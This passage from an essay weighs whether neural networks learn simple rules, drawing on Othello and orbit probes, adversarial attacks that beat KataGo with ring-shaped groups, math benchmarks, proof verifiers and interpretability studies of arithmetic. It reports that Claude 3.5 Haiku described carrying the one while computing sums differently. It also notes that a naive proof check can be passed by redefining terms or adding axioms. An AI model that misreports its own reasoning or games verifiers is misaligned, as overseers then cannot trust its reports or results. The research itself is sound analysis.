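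Decoding the board also does not show that the network would use it in any other task. A person who understands Othello can use the board to answer a new question, such as who has more discs on the edge. A network might compute the board to predict moves but not use it when learning something new.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this directly by looking at how a trained network extends a new task from a few examples. Their method is easiest to follow in the simplest world they studied, in which a walker starts at position 1 in a row of five and can step left, step right or stay. The lists "right, left" and "stay, stay" both end at position 1, while "right, stay" ends at position 2. The *inductive bias probe* then works as follows:

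1. Choose the state to test for, here the walker's position.
2. Invent a task by tossing a coin for each position. Position 1 might get "yes" and position 2 "no".
3. Train the network a little further on 100 examples of this task.
4. Record its answers for other lists of steps.
5. Repeat this for 100 invented tasks, starting from the same trained network each time, and compare the answers for pairs of lists.

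If two lists end at the same position, a network that relies on position should give them the same answer in every task. *R-IB*, the inductive bias towards respecting state, measures this. If two lists end at different positions, the answers should often differ, because the coin tosses were independent. *D-IB*, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, measures this. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Both scores are necessary, because a network that outputs "yes" for everything respects state perfectly but never distinguishes between states.

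The probe tests whether the network gives the same answer for every list that ends at the same position, not whether that answer is right. If the examples never include position 4, either answer is acceptable for the lists that end there.

In a solar system, two states are almost never exactly equal. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare the network with an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state. If the oracle's outputs for two inputs are similar across the tasks, the network's outputs should be similar too.

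### Orbits without gravity

For the solar system test, the researchers simulated ten million systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On systems it had not seen, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a model that predicts no movement. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

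The inductive bias probe gave very different results. Vafa and colleagues invented tasks whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

They then tested for gravity itself. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and the sun as

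F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. After further training on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, the network still predicted the other forces poorly. The researchers also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then applied *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. This produced five different formulas, such as

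F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁),

and three of the five did not include the distance at all. When they used an oracle with access to the true state, the same search found Newton's law every time.

The comparison with the oracle is somewhat unfair. The oracle was given the planet's mass, but the network could not work it out from the positions, because a light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test system in the training data, leaving distance as the only quantity that varies within a system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of more similar mass, whose movements reveal much more about both masses. The search then found F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is simpler but still wrong. The strange formulas are the search's best fit to predictions that follow no simple law, and are probably not what the network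 computes.

A smaller test gave three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force. The models were not told that these values were forces, and had to fill in the remaining ones. Most of the results were poor, although textbooks that state Newton's law are common in such models' training data. This is weak evidence about current systems, because the test covered only five solar systems and much stronger models have since replaced the three it used.

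The main experiment shows that the transformer predicted orbits accurately without learning Newton's law. It is less clear that the transformer failed to learn the shortest rule for its data. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an ellipse. Vafa and colleagues calculated the positions with Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. The equation contains no force, so a short program can predict every orbit in the training data without using the law of gravity.

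### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the walker and to Othello, with five types of network. For the walker, every network's most probable next step was always legal, but this is an easy test because "stay" is legal at every position. In Othello, the transformer's most probable move was legal 99.9% of the time. The table compares transformers trained to predict moves with transformers that started the new tasks from random weights.

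| Test | Started from random weights | First trained to predict moves |
|---|---|---|
| Walker: respecting state (R-IB) | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Walker: distinguishing state (D-IB) | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Othello: respecting state (R-IB) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Othello: distinguishing state (D-IB) | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
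| Edge balance (black's discs on the edge squares) | 96.7% | 99.6% |

By the probe's measure, learning to play Othello did not make the transformer rely more on the board. But it greatly improved the transformer's accuracy on new tasks whose answers depend only on the board, as the last three rows show. Vafa and colleagues emphasize that, across the different networks, better probe scores went with better results on these tasks (the correlations were between 0.46 and 0.97). For the transformer alone, though, the earlier training improved the results on these tasks without increasing its reliance on the board as measured by the probe. One possible reason is that the probe's tasks are arbitrary, since a coin toss sets the label for each board, while counting discs uses features that the network already computes.

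Vafa and colleagues then asked what the networks rely on if not the full board. Different boards can have the same legal moves, and the Othello transformer was more likely to treat such boards alike. Its D-IB score was 0.46 for these pairs, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. All five types of network showed this pattern in both worlds. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but with the right legal moves.

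This grouping fits what the networks were trained to do. The walker can make the same three moves from positions 2, 3 and 4, so which of these positions it is in doesn't affect the next prediction. The position matters later, because a single step left from position 2 reaches the end of the row. But a transformer can use the whole list of steps at each prediction, so it can compute the exact position when needed. A recurrent network has to carry the position forward in its internal state. This may be why one type of recurrent network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the walker, well above the transformer.

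The results are compatible with the Othello studies, because a network's activations can contain the whole board even if the network generalizes on a new task according to which moves are legal.

### Kepler's rule or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the orbit transformer had not learned about forces, starting with how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own symbol, so at the start of training the network had no information about which symbols stood for neighbouring places. The trained network had learned only a rough map. A linear probe for position reached an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. The network therefore could not measure distance accurately enough to compute a force that depends on it.

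They therefore gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the past positions during training, which taught the networks to correct their own mistakes before they built up.

The networks still did not learn Newton's law when given a long history. In networks given 100 past positions, a linear probe could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues gave the network only the last two positions, the probe could read the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

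Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they reveal the planet's velocity. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where the acceleration there is also 1, and Δt is 0.2. If the planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0), the first two terms give (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, giving (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true next position to three decimal places.

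These experiments support the idea that a transformer can find a simple physical rule, but the data did not determine which of the two short rules it found. The networks with a long history predicted more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to errors than working from two. Newton's rule appeared only when the designers hid most of the history, which they knew to do because they already knew Newton's laws. The set-up was also simpler than the original, with a single planet and the same sun in every example. Like the Othello probes, the linear probes show that the force is present in the activations, but not that the network would use it in a new task.

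### Learning from self-play

The orbit and Othello networks could learn only from the examples that researchers gave them, while AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go program, generated its own. It started with the rules and no human games, so it had to learn which moves were good but not which were legal.

A program of this kind has a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search procedure uses both to explore promising moves and the replies to them. Training then adjusts the network to predict the move that the search selected and the eventual winner of the game. Because the search looks ahead, the move it selects is usually better than the network's first guess. Training on these moves improves the network, which in turn improves the search.

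Self-play seems an ideal case for the simplicity argument, because only computing power limits the supply of games and the rules decide every winner without error. Idealized versions of self-play converge in theory to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but an actual program learns mainly from the kinds of positions that its own style of play produces.

### The circular-group attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for positions that self-play had missed. They targeted KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

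In Go, a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then surrounds it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. Often this estimate drops only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
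|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 steps, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary loses to amateurs, who don't fall for the ring. A Go expert among the researchers learned the trick from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

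To see how KataGo represents a ring, the researchers compared its network's activations on two boards that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was closed on one and had a gap on the other. The activations were similar through layer 25, but in layer 26 a few groups of units responded very differently. The network therefore reacts to a closed ring, but its estimate of who will win is badly wrong when there is one.

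### Attempts to repair the programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and found a way around each of them.

KataGo's developer had already begun starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings, and the original adversary then almost always lost. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further, it found larger and more elongated rings and beat a KataGo network from May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. Another adversary won 91% of its games against a slightly older network, at 512 steps, without using a ring. It got KataGo to give up two stones when a rule against repeating earlier positions blocked the recapture. KataGo's network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, but that input did not ensure that the network accounted for the rule's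 consequences.

The researchers then alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds, which made attacks harder but did not prevent them. The final defender nearly always beat the earlier attackers, as long as it could search a little. A new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The last attacker in the series won 42% of games even when the defender used 65,536 steps.

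The third defence changed the architecture. KataGo uses small filters that each process one part of the board at a time, and its developer suspected that it had learned a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues replaced the filters with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it through self-play to roughly the level of the best human players. An adapted attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 steps. They conclude that self-play is a likely cause and the filters are not, although they don't rule out that a much deeper network would avoid the problem.

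KataGo can also lose without an adversary. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, July 2026) reports that the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat it 2–1 in a match where he had a two-stone head start. He began the last game with an estimated 99% chance of winning, so the match reveals little about KataGo's play on even terms. Shin said that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. Self-play may contribute to this, because the search assumes an opponent who plays as KataGo would, and a risky trick rarely works against such an opponent.

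### Coverage, objective and bias

The ring attack shows that an exact rule may help a program very little on the positions it usually meets. If KataGo predicts a 99% chance of winning and then loses, its log loss for that prediction is about 6.6 bits. Suppose a correct treatment of rings would add 1,000 bits to the description of its network. The addition would shorten the total description, which includes prediction errors, only after about 150 such losses. If a dangerous ring occurs in one practice game in a million, that takes 150 million games. The flawed rule causes a loss in at most one practice game in a million, but the adversary makes the rare position occur in nearly every game.

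The premise that the data rule out simple but wrong alternatives fails in the original attack, as it does with the no-carry rule for addition.

For the orbits, the Othello boards and the walker, the training objective is the more likely problem. The networks were trained to predict the next position or move, and they did so very well. But knowing Newton's law doesn't improve predictions of an elliptical orbit, so training on more orbits of the same kind would not help the network learn it. The force would matter in a task where two bodies collide or a rocket fires its engine.

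The bias is easiest to see when the data stay the same and the result changes. Liu and colleagues got either an ellipse or a force from the same orbits by changing how many past positions the network could see. The defended Go programs are a less direct test, but they are more troubling for the simplicity argument. They practised against many rings, yet what they learned did not transfer reliably to rings of a slightly different shape, a difference human players hardly notice. More varied attacks during training might eventually fix this, as Tseng and colleagues suggest. But a person can state the general rule in a sentence: follow the connected stones all the way round, and check whether any empty point next to them is left. That rule involves a loop, so it may not be short for a network, like the odd-number rule for switches.

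## Frontier systems in mathematics and code

Language models have begun to settle open problems in mathematics, often with proofs that a computer has checked. If a preference for simplicity explains success in formal domains, it should explain much of this record. But these systems combine a trained network with a vast amount of human text, long computation on each question, software tools and often a verifier, so we can't tell from a good result which of these was responsible.

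### Questions with known answers

FrontierMath, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Tier 4 contains the hardest ones. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% in a single run, and 17% at least once across two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The next large gain was GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38%, reported in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set.

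The correction makes the first and last figures hard to compare exactly, because errors in the test may have caused some early failures. For instance, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that a faulty grader had affected earlier scores on one problem. But such errors can't explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

Leaked answers could also explain the scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 problems in the older Tier 4 set, with their solutions, while Epoch kept the other 20 private. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of the private ones. With so few problems, the difference could be due to chance, but leaked answers would have made the model do better on the problems OpenAI has. The scores are therefore good evidence of generalization, at least for that model. They don't show what the model learned to generalize, and in the GPT-5 Pro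 runs the models could also search the web and run code.

### Open problems with a fixed budget

An open problem has no published solution to memorize. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, selects 68 open conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The conjectures are stated in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof is code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. To solve a problem, a model had to write a proof of the conjecture or its negation that passed this check.

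Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It could run programs and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but it had no internet access or human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

One of the two concerned how many colours are needed to colour a *graph*, a set of points with lines between some of them, so that linked points always have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it was very close to needing only two. Astra proved that if the finite parts are close enough to needing two, three colours are enough for the whole graph.

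Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. These raised the total to five conjectures:

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs whose finite parts nearly need only two colours | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Prime factors of sums of two numbers | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Sets of numbers in which every selection has a different sum | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
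| Graphs with enough lines to contain every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| How fast the number of lines can grow when a pattern is forbidden | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total. On a first look, the six disproofs of the colouring conjecture used three different arguments, and the four proofs about prime factors also used three. Repeated searches therefore didn't all arrive at one simplest proof, although whether two proofs are really different is partly a matter of taste.

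Testing with a fixed budget gives a success rate under known conditions, but that rate isn't a limit on what AI systems can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, and that many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results came from one fixed procedure, using an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation each. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems.

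About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Most therefore relied on human readers to find mistakes, and readers soon found some. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

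Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. They would help test the simplicity argument. If it is right, the model should do better on problems with short solutions than on equally well-studied problems with long ones. Nobody outside the company can check this from the successes alone. Some mathematicians suspect that the model chose many of the questions itself, which would make the comparison even harder.

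OpenAI announced more results on 26 October but withheld the longest proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes it as a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so the result remains a claim until others can examine it.

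### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, so the games test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules from a few observations. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, depending on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

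| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The trained weights, and any preferences that training built into them, are the same in every row and column. At low effort, preserving the earlier reasoning adds 80 percentage points. The network's bias alone would not account for this gain, although it may still be what allows the model to use its memory well.

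Astra's notes are the most direct sign in these results that a model was using short rules. It described each game in its own compact shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a version of the test where it could write programs, it built a model of a maze game and compared the model's predictions with what happened. With the Provider Adapter harness, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This looks much more like recovering structure than a high score on familiar questions does.

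However, the games suit the argument unusually well. People designed their fixed, deterministic rules for other people to discover, so the true rules are short and a wrong guess soon leads to a wrong prediction. Short notes are also practical when a model can carry forward only its notes. ARC Prize itself says the test doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### How a verifier makes up for a weak preference

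A learner that gives one answer has to rank the right answer first. With a verifier, it only has to propose the right answer at some point. Suppose a model writes a correct proof with probability p, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of N attempts is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 1 in 1,000, a single attempt almost always fails, but at least one of 3,000 attempts succeeds 95% of the time. The checker then picks out the correct proof. Without a checker, the user would have to find about three correct proofs among the 3,000 attempts.

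A verifier reduces how strongly a model must favour the right answer, but only by the logarithm of the number of attempts. If the model gives an answer probability 2^(−K), so that its code length under the model is K bits, finding it takes about 2^K attempts. A million checked attempts therefore make up for about 20 bits of missing preference, and a billion for about 30, but neither can make up for 200.

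Finding long proofs still depends heavily on the model's accuracy at each step. If a proof takes 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, a whole proof is correct about once in 23,000 attempts. At 90% per step, the chance is about 2 in 10^46, and no search would succeed. But if the verifier can check each step separately, the 90% model needs only about 1,100 attempts at individual steps, because it can repeat a failed step without starting the proof again. As with the staircase functions, intermediate signs of progress can matter more than the length of the answer.

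The Erdős attempts fit this picture. Some conjectures were solved in one attempt out of three, so a few more attempts would probably have solved any similar problem. The 172 attempts on the 56 unsolved conjectures all failed. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of this would have been about 1 in 7,000; with a 1% chance, it would have been 18%. For most of these problems, the chance of proposing a proof within the budget was therefore probably small, and the quality of the checker made no difference.

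*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) measured how repeated attempts affect success at coding tasks. One open model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults in one attempt. With 250 attempts at each fault, at least one attempt passed the tests for 56% of them. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of fixing each fault on every attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, so it must have had almost no chance on many of the remaining 44%.

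Computers have been able to check proofs for decades, which is a reason to credit recent progress to the proposals rather than the verifiers. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) recounts that in 1956, Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist could prove 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* by searching with rules written by hand. The biggest change since then is that language models propose far better candidates, and a preference for simplicity is one possible reason.

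### Training against a verifier

A verifier can also improve the proposals themselves. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes several attempts at a problem, the verifier checks them, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. In DeepSeek's report on its model R1 (2025), training that mainly rewarded correct final answers raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 15.6% to 71.0% with one attempt per problem. The model's architecture and original training text stayed the same.

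This method needs some successes to start from. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average and gets 64 attempts, there is a 94% chance that all of them fail and the model learns nothing from the problem. Earlier training therefore has to make the right answer likely enough to appear among the attempts.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given a large number of attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more reliably choose methods they already had. The models studied were much weaker than those that now solve open problems, so longer training may well add methods too.

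### What the human record supplies

If reinforcement learning mostly selects among methods a model already has, the text it first learned from becomes more important. An example is OpenAI's disproof in May 2026 of the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose model that it had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem, according to Quanta Magazine, and human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Although the model combined the ideas in a new way, mathematicians had already developed and named those ideas.

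Named theorems make proofs shorter because a Lean proof can cite a theorem from Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, in a single line. If the theorem isn't there, the model has to prove it first, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that this may take more work than the main argument. The same proof can therefore be short or long depending on what others have already added to the library. This is close to what Ebtekar and colleagues call accessibility, and it supports a preference for short descriptions only when length is measured in a language that mathematicians spent centuries building.

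It can be hard to tell a new combination from an old result. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls that OpenAI researchers faced a backlash in October 2025 after announcing that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems. The model had found existing solutions in published papers. If a problem is still open when a model attempts it, the model can't retrieve a published solution, but its own solution may still be a small change to a known method.

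Tools seem to matter less than one might expect, at least for proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom cite tests on a different set of conjectures, in which neither the offline library of papers nor the more elaborate agent software improved accuracy over a basic agent with minimal tools. The most likely explanation is that the model had already learned what it needed from the papers, though the conjectures in those tests may also have been easier.

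### When the check is wrong

When a search uses a faulty verifier, the verifier has to be more reliable if fewer of the candidates are correct. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is correct, and the verifier accepts every correct candidate but also one in 1,000 wrong ones. Only about 9% of the candidates it accepts are then correct.

Software is usually verified with tests, which can reject correct programs and accept incorrect ones. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real programming tasks. It had examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. Scores on this benchmark therefore depend on memory and on luck in matching what the tests expect, as well as on programming skill.

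Formal proofs are much safer, but only if the checker is strict. A submission could pass a naive check by redefining a term in the conjecture so that the statement becomes trivial, or by adding the desired result as an axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom used a checker that requires the statement and its definitions to match a trusted copy, allows only three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

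A proof checker guarantees only the formal statement. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. According to the Hindustan Times, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result may still be correct, but the computer didn't check the argument in the paper.

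People have to check proofs written in ordinary language. In the second round of First Proof, a set of research problems whose authors had kept the solutions private, thirty experts refereed 39 submissions. Human refereeing is far too slow for a search through thousands of candidates, which an automatic verifier makes possible.

### Language models as compressors

None of this measures whether language models prefer short descriptions. Compression is a more direct test, if the total includes the size of the model as well as the compressed data.

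*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) reports how well Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained mostly on text, compresses images and sound. Chinchilla compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It compressed recordings of speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a format designed for sound. These results are evidence that the model can pick up regularities in unfamiliar data.

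But these figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each test set was at most one gigabyte, so the model and the compressed data together are far larger than the original data. It is fairer to compare the model's size with all the text it was trained on. Chinchilla trained on about 1.4 trillion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that such models process, so its weights add 0.8 bits per token. The model easily saves more than that, so it does compress its training text, though not necessarily to anywhere near the shortest possible length.

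*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared about 30 public models and found that those that compressed new text better also had higher average scores on 12 benchmarks, with a correlation of around 0.95 in magnitude. This fits Sutskever's argument that good compression requires a model to use the regularities in its data, but it also fits the possibility that larger models with more training do better at everything. A correlation across models can't distinguish between these explanations. The compression measure also excludes the description length of the weights, which a simplicity bias should keep small.

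### Error bounds for large models

The Occam bound counts the weights. Lotfi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first informative bounds of this kind for language models. A model that gives the next token a probability near zero can have an almost unlimited log loss, so they mixed its predictions with a uniform guess. With a 10% weight on the uniform guess and 50,257 possible tokens, the loss can never exceed about 19 bits. They also restricted training to a small number of adjustable directions in weight space, so that the trained model had a short description.

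For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the bound on the loss was about 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for uniform guessing. The bound therefore proves that the model learned something that carries over to new text, but a model that predicted from token frequencies alone would probably do about as well as the bound guarantees. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) later counted individual tokens rather than whole documents as observations, and obtained informative bounds for Llama 2 with 70 billion weights.

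*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, by Finzi and colleagues (2025), examines why larger models should have better guarantees even though they have more weights to describe. When developers divide computing power well between model size and data, the training text grows in proportion to the model, at roughly 20 tokens per weight. At 4 bits per weight, describing the model then takes 0.2 bits per training token, whatever its size. With a maximum loss of 19 bits, the simple bound therefore limits the gap between training and true loss to about 5 bits per token for models of any size.

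Finzi and colleagues improve on this with a bound that depends on how much the loss varies from token to token rather than on its largest possible value. This variation shrinks as models grow. Larger models also lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded to a few bits, and both effects tighten the guarantee. The researchers connect the smaller loss of accuracy to the amount of information a model takes in, which grows more slowly than its capacity.

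This is the best evidence that large language models are simple in a measurable sense, since the length of their effective description grows more slowly than the number of weights. It shows that a model with a trillion weights need not be memorizing its training data. The bound guarantees only a small gap between training and test performance on text from the same source. A collection of thousands of shallow rules could satisfy it as well as a few deep ones.

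### Arithmetic inside language models

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out which kind of rule it has learned, and arithmetic is the easiest case. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied how several open models, including versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights, solve problems such as 226 − 68. The models relied mostly on a small set of artificial neurons. Each neuron responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers lying in a certain range, by raising the scores of the answers that fit it. The researchers found no single procedure behind the models' answers.

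Several patterns together can pick out an answer that none of them gives alone. Suppose one neuron boosts answers between 150 and 180, another boosts answers that end in 8, and a third boosts answers just below 160. Only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues found that combinations of this kind explained most of the models' accuracy. Saved copies of one model from during its training showed that the same mechanism was already the main source of correct answers early on, so it wasn't left over from a phase of memorization that a proper algorithm later replaced.

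Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly method of addition in similar models. The models represented numbers as points on a helix, which combines a number's size with its position on circles with several periods, such as 10 and 100. They added numbers by a method much like the Clock algorithm for modular addition. The two accounts may overlap, since a neuron that responds to position on one circle would appear to follow a rule about last digits.

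*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and computed its last digit, 5, along another. When asked how it got 95, it described the textbook method of carrying the one. The model could state this short rule but hadn't used it to compute the answer.

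These findings count against the strong version of the simplicity argument. Addition has a very short rule, and examples of it are common in the training text, yet the models used many partial rules that cover a limited range of numbers. A defender could plausibly reply that these partial rules are a simple solution for a transformer that must answer in one pass, without a loop, but would then have to give up the claim that the model recovers the rule people would write down.

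All of these models are older and far weaker than GPT-6 Astra, but better scores in newer models don't settle whether the internal method has changed. A current system can get a long sum right by writing it out digit by digit or running a line of Python, even if the network still adds by rules of thumb. A Lean proof of an Erdős conjecture is likewise correct whatever produced it, so its correctness is only weak evidence about whether the network that proposed it favours simple rules.

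## Why the argument is weakest for open-ended problems

Before AI systems settled some of the Erdős conjectures, nobody knew how to prove or refute them, but everyone knew what would count as a solution. Each conjecture had an exact statement, and a proof checker could recognize a correct proof. A mathematician who is deciding which conjecture to work on, or whether to change fields, has nothing comparable. Proving a conjecture is an open problem, while choosing a research direction is an open-ended one. Many tasks fall between the two:

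| Task | Fixed goal? | Fixed set of possible answers? | What can a program check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove or refute a given conjecture | yes | yes, formal proofs | whether the proof is correct |
| Find an interesting new theorem | only roughly | yes, formal statements with proofs | whether the theorem is true |
| Decide what to research next | no | no | very little |

A computer could produce any number of new theorems by adding pairs of huge numbers that nobody has added before. A proof checker would accept them all, but no journal would publish them.

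### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines open-endedness for a system that produces a series of things, relative to an observer who tries to predict them. For example, the system could be a laboratory that publishes papers, and the observer could be a student at another laboratory. Let ℓ(t, T) be the student's error in predicting paper T after reading the first t papers, and let E be the average over any randomness. The laboratory is open-ended for this student if it meets two conditions.

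*Novelty* means that some later paper is always harder to predict. For every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

*Learnability* means that reading more papers always helps. Whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In another version of the definition, the error is the number of bits needed to describe a paper to someone who has read the first t. With invented numbers, an open-ended laboratory might look like this:

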